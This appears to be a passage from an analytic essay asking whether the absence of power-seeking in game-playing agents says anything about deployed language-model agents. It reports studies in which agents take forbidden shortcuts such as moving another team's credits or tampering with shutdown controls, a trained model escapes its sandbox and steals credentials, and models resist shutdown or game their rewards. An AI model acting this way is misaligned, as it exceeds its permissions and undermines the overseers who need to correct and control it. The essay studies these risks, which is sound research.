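AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence is a relation between what an agent does and features inside it, such as its preferences, so behavior isn't coherent just because an outside observer can rationalize it. This is correct, but it helps a tester only if they can learn about those preferences from something other than the behavior in question. In a game experiment, the tester can at least name the quantity the agent is supposed to pursue, such as games won, before it plays.

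### When a maximizer must take resources

The charge fails if the theory specifies beforehand when the behavior must occur. Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out such conditions in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), before DeepMind introduced AlphaZero or AlphaStar. They compare the prediction with playing against a very strong chess program, where you can predict who will win even though you can't predict the program's moves.

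The model divides the world into separate regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Its resources determine which actions are available, and actions can consume or produce resources. Each region's final state has a value for the agent, and its utility is the sum of these values. The agent is indifferent to a region if every outcome there has the same value.

A plan in one region is a "cheap lunch" if it may need some resources but never uses them up, and also produces new ones. Solar panels are their example, because the panels eventually pay back the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent must take resources from a region it is indifferent to, under every optimal strategy, if

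- the agent can carry out a cheap lunch there with resources it doesn't need elsewhere,
- the lunch supplies the resources for some strategy in the other regions, and
- that strategy achieves more than the agent could achieve without the region's resources.

If the agent does care about the region, it still takes resources when

utility elsewhere with the resources > best utility elsewhere without them + the most that the region's state can matter to it.

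A chess program might win 90% of its games and lose the rest, but win 97% if it could also use another user's processors. The model leaves out chance, so average reward stands in for utility here. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the extra processors raise average reward from 0.80 to 0.94. If the program can take them without lasting loss, a maximizer will do so unless the state of the other user's computer matters to it by at least 0.14. If no move affects that computer, the theorem's conditions aren't met. If the program would win every game anyway, optimal play is compatible with either taking the processors or leaving them. In both of these cases, a null result carries no weight.

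A toy example in the same paper yields a prediction that an observation could refute. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burned. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the rows it cares about. Suppose it is indifferent to one row of eight bits, and the other rows contain at least eight 0s. A maximizer will burn at least seven of the eight. If it left two intact and a 0 remained elsewhere, it could have burned one of them and turned that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, it must have burned a bit in a row it cares about when it could have burned one of those two instead. Finding two intact bits in the eight-bit row would therefore show that the agent wasn't maximizing the number of 1s in the other rows.

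The model is less helpful with real programs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that exact maximization is impossible in any realistic environment, and that their model can't determine when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. They are confident only about what a sufficiently powerful agent would do if it could figure out how. Shutdown is also awkward to represent, because the agent isn't part of the world it acts on. They have to add a rule that certain states take away all of the agent's useful actions.

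Arepo's complaint is most persuasive here. As long as nobody specifies how capable an agent has to be, a defender can blame any null result on a lack of ability. An experimenter can rule out that explanation by measuring the ability separately.

### Conditions for a fair test

A null result carries real weight only when four conditions hold, and an experimenter can check all of them before the test.

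| Condition | A case where it fails | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| An outlet exists | Chess on paper | Operate it by hand and confirm that it works |
| The agent can find it | A glitch in StarCraft that takes 300 precise actions | In a separate run, reward a copy of the agent for using it |
| Using it brings a gain | An off switch in games whose interrupted results don't count | Compare the best possible reward with and without it |
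| The horizon is long enough | Processors that pay off only in later games | Examine how much weight the agent gives to later reward |

The test is weaker if any one of these conditions is less likely to hold. Suppose the outlet certainly exists, and a maximizer has a 90% chance of finding it, a 95% chance of gaining from it and a 95% chance of looking far enough ahead. If these chances are independent, it uses the outlet with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81, which is close to the 0.8 in the earlier case. If the chance of finding the outlet were 1% instead, the probability would be less than 0.01, and the test would be about as uninformative as a sealed game.

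The horizon matters because gaining power often lowers reward now and raises it later. Suppose getting extra processors lowers a program's expected reward by 0.05 in the current game and raises it by 0.01 in every later game. A maximizer of AlphaZero's game-by-game reward would never get them. A maximizer that gives each game 80% of the weight of the one before would value the later gains at 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.64 + ...) = 0.04, so it wouldn't get them either. At 90%, the later gains are worth 0.09, so it would get them.

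Palisade Research's chess experiment shows why ability has to be tested separately. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered with the game only after a hint, so inability probably doesn't explain why they didn't tamper without one. They may not have predicted that they would lose, which would have left them no reason to tamper, or they may not have been trying to win by every available means. The experiment doesn't show whether o1 and o3-mini, which never tampered, were unable to or didn't try.

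A defender of the theory also has to predict when an agent will pass up a chance to pursue an instrumental goal. For example, if an agent has already shown it can find a button that disables an interruption, the defender could predict that it will press the button in at least 80% of episodes in which the interruption would reduce its reward, and in at most 5% of the others. If the agent pressed it equally often in both kinds of episode, the defender would have to accept that this agent probably isn't a maximizer of that reward, or that maximizers don't behave as the theory predicts.

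An agent that understands it is in a test might leave the outlet alone so that nobody corrects it, and none of the four checks rules out this explanation for a null result. If this raised a maximizer's probability of doing nothing from 0.2 to 0.7, a null result would lower a prior of 50% only to 42%. A defender who uses this explanation has to include it in the forecast, and can't apply it to AlphaZero, which had no information about anything except the board.

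## From games to open-ended deployment

AlphaZero received a board position and returned a move. Companies now sell language-model agents that read files, run commands, send messages and spend money to carry out whatever task a user gives them. Open-ended deployment means using an agent on varied tasks with access to real tools, networks, money or people. It differs from a closed game in five ways that affect whether evidence from one applies to the other.

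| | Game-playing agents | Agents in open-ended deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets | None, or a few software flaws | Commands, accounts, network connections |
| Knowledge of the world | The game only | Computers, companies and people |
| Time horizon | Usually one game | Minutes to weeks, sometimes longer |
| Variety of goals | One fixed reward | A new instruction for each task |
| Source of behavior | Reward, sometimes after imitating human games | Human text, then reward |

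### What seeking power requires

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "going rogue" to mean an AI seeking power in ways its designers didn't intend. He groups the conditions this requires under agency, motivation and incentives.

Agency requires the AI to search over plans, pick one by some criterion, and stick with it long enough to carry it out. At least one of the plans it considers must also involve going rogue, so the AI needs to know enough about the world to recognize a route to power and what the power would be good for. A chess program searches over plans, but none of them involve going rogue. A language model could consider such a plan because its training text covers passwords, cloud accounts and off switches. But Carlsmith points out that a model may be able to plan without using that ability to produce its output. A model trained on human text might instead be continuing a familiar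 kind of story, so the source of an agent's behavior matters.

The motivation condition requires the AI to care at least a little about causing some outcome, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to break in and get it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs with unlimited time horizons, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale resource gathering. But people will also want help with longer tasks, such as growing a company over five years. The variety of goals also matters, because administrator access or a bigger budget helps with many different tasks. Training on thousands of tasks could therefore strengthen a general tendency to get such things in a way that training on chess alone could not.

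The incentive condition is that going rogue must be the AI's best option overall, which depends on the outlets it has. Carlsmith considers how well the AI would do by its own standards without going rogue (satisfaction), how much it values the power (ambition), how much it dislikes what it must do to get the power (inhibition), and how much it dislikes a failed attempt (failure aversion). If p is the chance of success, one simple way to combine them is that going rogue is worthwhile when

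p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. Suppose she values the money at 60, the lying and stealing at −20, failure at −50 and her ordinary job at 10. Stealing is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 50 = −5, which is less than 10, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above two thirds.

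In Q*bert, an agent that jumped off a platform to kill an enemy risked only points and lives. An agent that a company has deployed has many more ways to seek power, but it may also have more to lose, since its operators can shut it down or retrain it. So having more ways to seek power doesn't necessarily make an agent seek it more. Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that come close to meeting the agency and motivation conditions, because good assistants and employees meet them. He finds the case for the incentive condition much less clear. The traditional argument for it assumed an AI that could take over the world easily and by many routes, so it would hardly have to consider failure and could avoid any route it disliked.

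### Many goals that fit the same training

An agent's training may not reveal whether it would accept or avoid being shut down. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies an agent that faces this choice in a situation it never encountered in training.

They define a goal as a reward for each state, and call it compatible with training if the agent's behavior in training was optimal for it. In the game where the coin always lay at the far right, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both compatible. The rewards of states the agent never visited made no difference to its behavior in training, so we can shuffle them and still have a compatible goal.

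In the new situation, one action shuts the agent down permanently, and the others lead to more unvisited states. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If it gives each step's reward 90% of the weight of the previous step's, a state that it reaches immediately and never leaves is worth ten times the reward for one visit. If shutdown has a reward of 100 and that state has a reward of 4, shutdown is worth 100 and staying on is worth 40. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 4 and staying on is worth 1,000.

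Swapping the shutdown reward with that of a different repeatable state gives a different goal that favors staying on. If there are n such states, the goals that favor staying on outnumber those that favor shutdown by at least n to 1. Ignoring ties, they make up at least

n / (n + 1)

of the compatible goals. With nine such states, that is 90%. If training picks a compatible goal at random, the agent has at least a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown.

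A state counts toward n only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that takes 20 steps to reach counts, because its total is about 1.35 (0.9^19 × 10), but one that takes 25 steps doesn't, because its total is about 0.80. More states count for a more farsighted agent, so a larger share of its compatible goals favors staying on.

The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it optimally, but the habits researchers found in KataGo and Leela's network are a reason to doubt this. It also assumes that training picks at random among the compatible goals, whereas real training could heavily favor some of them. A language model trained on many instructions may be far more likely to learn "stop when someone tells you to" than to learn an arbitrary value for a state it never visited. Thorstad's objection to shuffling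 rewards applies here too, since a shuffled goal may be one that no training process would produce.

The argument also requires that no reward be negative. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −1, and the only alternative is to stay in a state with a reward of −2 at each of ten steps, for a total of −20, so shutdown is better. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth −2 and staying on worth −10, so shutdown is still better and the argument fails.

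Krakovna and Kramar also assume a finite number of states and no way back from the new situation to any state the agent visited in training. An agent that refuses to shut down so that it can return to its usual work violates the second assumption. Developers can violate another assumption by offering shutdown during training and rewarding the agent for accepting it. The theorem would then no longer cover that kind of shutdown, though it could still cover an unfamiliar kind. The theorem depends on substantial assumptions about both the agent's goals and its environment, and Tarsney argues that results which depend on either give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for most goals.

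n/(n + 1) is therefore a poor forecast for any real agent. The concept of a compatible goal is more useful because it shows why good behavior in a closed game is weak reassurance. AlphaZero's games are compatible with it placing any value on a power switch, since none of them contained one.

### Agents that learn from experience

Whether future agents resemble the game-playing programs depends partly on how they learn. In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted an "era of experience" in which agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They argued that language models had bypassed much of reinforcement learning, because human data had reduced the need to explore and human judgments had replaced a system's own estimates of long-term value. The agents they predicted would learn over long periods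 from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate and sleep if the goal was fitness.

Such an agent would resemble AlphaZero in the last row of the table and today's language-model agents in the other four rows. Neither kind of system provides direct evidence about an agent that combines these traits.

Silver and Sutton acknowledged that an agent might pursue its reward in ways people dislike. They proposed making the reward depend partly on user feedback, so people could correct a bad reward before it caused serious harm. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this leaves the main technical problem unsolved. An agent that earns reward when its user reports being satisfied can also earn it by deceiving or pressuring the user. If it expects people to change its reward, it may have a reason to stop them. Byrnes thinks it makes little difference whether the agent reasons about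 its reward or has come to treat ruthless behavior as normal.

Games can't settle this disagreement. Engineers could change AlphaZero's reward whenever they liked because AlphaZero had no way to interfere, so their success doesn't show that correction would work on an agent that could interfere.

Byrnes expects developers to be able to train flagrant lying and cheating out of models, using the same kind of feedback that teaches them to get math answers right. He also notes that an agent that never stops learning is rarely in an unfamiliar situation for long, which weakens Krakovna and Kramar's argument. But he makes an exception for irreversible actions, because an agent that has copied itself somewhere its operators can't reach may never receive corrective feedback.

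### Office tasks with a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests directly whether current agents take such opportunities, using seven tasks that resemble remote office work. An agent works at a terminal with files, policies, logs and tools, and can finish the job by an official route or a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent's computer is due for shutdown, and the agent can tamper with the controls to keep the machine running while it finishes its analyses.

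The study tested ten models on eight versions of each task. Each model ran each version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. Software checked what the agents had done to the files and services, so the results didn't depend on the models' stated reasons. The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

In the baseline version, the official route worked and a policy forbade the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, the count rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical did not change the rate, and adding existential stakes barely changed it.

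Two other versions come close to Ward and colleagues' test for whether something is a means. The policy permitted the shortcut in both, but it helped with the task in only one. The models took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it didn't, as we would expect if they used it as a means of finishing the task. Because the shortcut was allowed, the comparison doesn't show whether they would break a rule for the same reason. The increase when the official route was blocked is better evidence that they would.

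The agents had different goals in the seven tasks, and their shortcuts included taking resources and resisting shutdown. This makes the study a better test of Bostrom's thesis than a game with one reward, but 73 of the 86 cases came from three tasks.

When the official route was blocked, the models still did not use the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. Given the same budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Those 173 runs count against the view that these models maximize task completion by any available means, although some models may not have worked out how to use the shortcut.

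The researchers also read the transcripts of the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent used the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before acting. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests. The agents seem mostly to have improvised once they got stuck.

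In a follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official route blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A policy reminder, a rule in the prompt and an approved way to report the obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18. In Carlsmith's terms, the reporting option made the honest alternative more satisfactory while leaving the shortcut available.

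### Training that rewards cheating

The office tasks tested finished models, so they can't show how training produced the behavior. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* examines that question by training language models with reinforcement learning in four games with built-in flaws. One game let a model tamper with its reward, and another let it evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

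*Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic did something similar on a much larger scale. Anthropic trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on many of the company's real training tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. It then stole credentials and attacked computer systems inside and outside the company to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

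Stealing credentials to reach an answer key is clearly a means to an end, and a much less direct one than the Q*bert agent's jump. But Hacker-Opus also gave dangerous advice about weapons when a researcher asked for it, which wouldn't have helped it get an answer key. The training therefore seems to have done more to its behavior than make it pursue reward. Anthropic considers the model a plausible stand-in for what its normal training might produce without serious efforts to prevent and detect cheating. Its behavior doesn't show how often models trained with those efforts behave this way.

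In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (August 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

### Imitation and instructions

A skeptic can point out that people had told all these agents to succeed, and that the agents learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that escape their makers. The agents' apparent instrumental goals may then be obedience or imitation.

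Results from InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark of 76 written scenarios, give the skeptic some support. The scenarios fall into six categories, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and deception. Models only write responses and don't carry out the plans they propose. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested several Qwen3 models on the scenarios, adding one of two short endings to the prompt. One instructed the model to put its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed, while the other required openness and forbade resisting shutdown. A second language model judged the responses.

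The larger instruction-trained model proposed or endorsed instrumental behavior in 81.69% of its valid responses with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. This tendency is hardly a fixed drive if a short piece of text can almost remove it. But both endings told the model how to behave, so the comparison doesn't show what it would do without either. For the corresponding base model, which had no instruction training, the rate fell from 60% to about 25%. Training on human text alone can evidently produce the behavior, though base models also follow instructions less reliably.

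Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs. They attribute many of these cases to overeagerness, which led to excessive role-playing and goal-seeking. Sabotage tended to fall close to zero in more realistic environments with no nudges toward misbehavior. Anthropic also urges caution about failure rates from audits that search for failures, since researchers often tailor the scenarios to particular models. It adds that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being evaluated.

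*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the criticism that apparent resistance to shutdown may result from conflicting instructions. If someone tells a model to finish a set of problems and also to allow a shutdown before it has finished, the model can't do both. Its choice may show only which instruction it prioritized.

These results can still be evidence of instrumental goal pursuit even though the agents were told to succeed. Omohundro's robot also got its goal from its designers, and he predicted what it would do to achieve that goal. When an agent is told to keep a service running and takes another team's credits to do it, the instruction supplies the goal but the agent chooses the means. The case is different when the instruction names the means. Tangermann recounts Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its Mythos model had escaped a sandbox in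 a test that challenged it to do so. That escape is evidence of ability but weak evidence of instrumental goal pursuit.

Imitation is harder to rule out, because people also take shortcuts when the official route is blocked and ignore useless ones. A model that imitated people well could produce the pattern Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found without comparing plans.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

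Emergence AI built a test that runs for much longer. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a simulated town where language-model agents live together for weeks or months, with access to live real-world data. The agents have memories and more than 120 tools each, and they can steal, intimidate, punch and set fire to buildings. Live Science's article *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* brought the project to wider attention in September 2026.

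The agents had identical roles and starting conditions, but the results varied widely with the model. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that a town of ten Grok agents had no survivors after four days. The GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten agents, though there was little violence. All ten Gemini agents survived, despite conflict and property destruction toward the end, and three agents survived in a town with a mix of models.

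If every capable agent had a strong drive to preserve itself, we might expect these towns to turn out more alike. The GPT-5-mini result is especially hard to explain as ruthless self-preservation. But the agents may have tried to survive and failed, and a count of survivors can't show whether they tried. The designers also supplied the crimes as actions, just as the designers of Gathering supplied the beam, so a theft in the town doesn't show that an agent invented stealing as a means. Live Science reports that the researchers attribute the crimes to the time the agents had to develop distinct personalities, which is closer to the skeptic's account than to Omohundro's.

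### Seeking power without a workable plan

Agents that imitate people or act out of habit may still be dangerous. Taylor thinks a model's persona and training can give it a tendency to seek power for no further purpose, but emphasizes that its abilities may be very uneven. A model can be very good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, and bad at judging whether a successful hack helps a larger plan succeed.

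Such an agent wouldn't meet Carlsmith's incentive condition, because the rogue option isn't its best one. In the formula, p is close to zero, so a rational agent with any failure aversion would do nothing. Taylor's agent carries out the first steps anyway, and it can do real damage before the plan fails. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking, and so recommends more attention to what Carlsmith calls option control, or shaping what an AI is able to do. A closed game is an extreme form of option control, since it limits what the player can do whatever the player's motives are.

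KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show that a program can be superhuman overall and still play some positions badly. They also show that it isn't a perfect maximizer, but the same imperfection in an agent with network access would not be very reassuring, because errors of judgment can also lead to harmful acts.

### Which inferences from games survive

The absence of instrumental goal pursuit in closed games doesn't show that it will be absent in open-ended deployment. AlphaZero left its off switch alone, but none of its moves could have affected the switch, whereas an agent that can run commands may be able to. The skill of game-playing programs doesn't support the inference either. AlphaZero shows that an agent can plan superbly within one domain while ignoring everything outside it. That is some reassurance about other agents with equally narrow training and outputs, but it is weak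 evidence about an agent that has learned about computers and companies and can act on both.

A perfect maximizer in AlphaZero's place would have behaved the same way, but opponents of the inference can't take that as evidence that deployed agents are maximizers. The office tasks suggest that most current models are not, at least with respect to finishing their assigned task.

Evidence about how agents used the options they had carries over much better. In the Atari games, agents learned tricks that raised the score in ways the designers hadn't intended, and language models trained on flawed tasks learned to exploit the flaws. In both cases, reinforcement learning strengthened behavior that earned reward, whether or not the designers wanted it. The inference from games to deployment is weaker when developers fix the flaws or train against the resulting behavior.

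The lesson of the keys-and-chests experiment also applies to deployment. An agent can behave correctly throughout training and still pursue the wrong thing when conditions change. This is a bigger problem in deployment than in a maze, because users constantly bring unfamiliar situations that nobody can list in advance.

A looser parallel is that agents in Gathering fired at their rivals more often when apples were scarce, and language models took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route was blocked. But each Gathering agent had trained under one level of scarcity, while the language models responded to the blocked route without further training. The game therefore supports the claim that training can produce such behavior, but not the claim that an agent will discover it when the need arises.

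Games also have an advantage over tests of language models because their agents need no human text. OpenAI's hiders weren't trained on text, so they can't have copied the idea of locking up the ramps from a story. Likewise, if an agent trained from scratch treated DeepMind's interruption button as a means to many different goals, imitation of human writing could not explain it.
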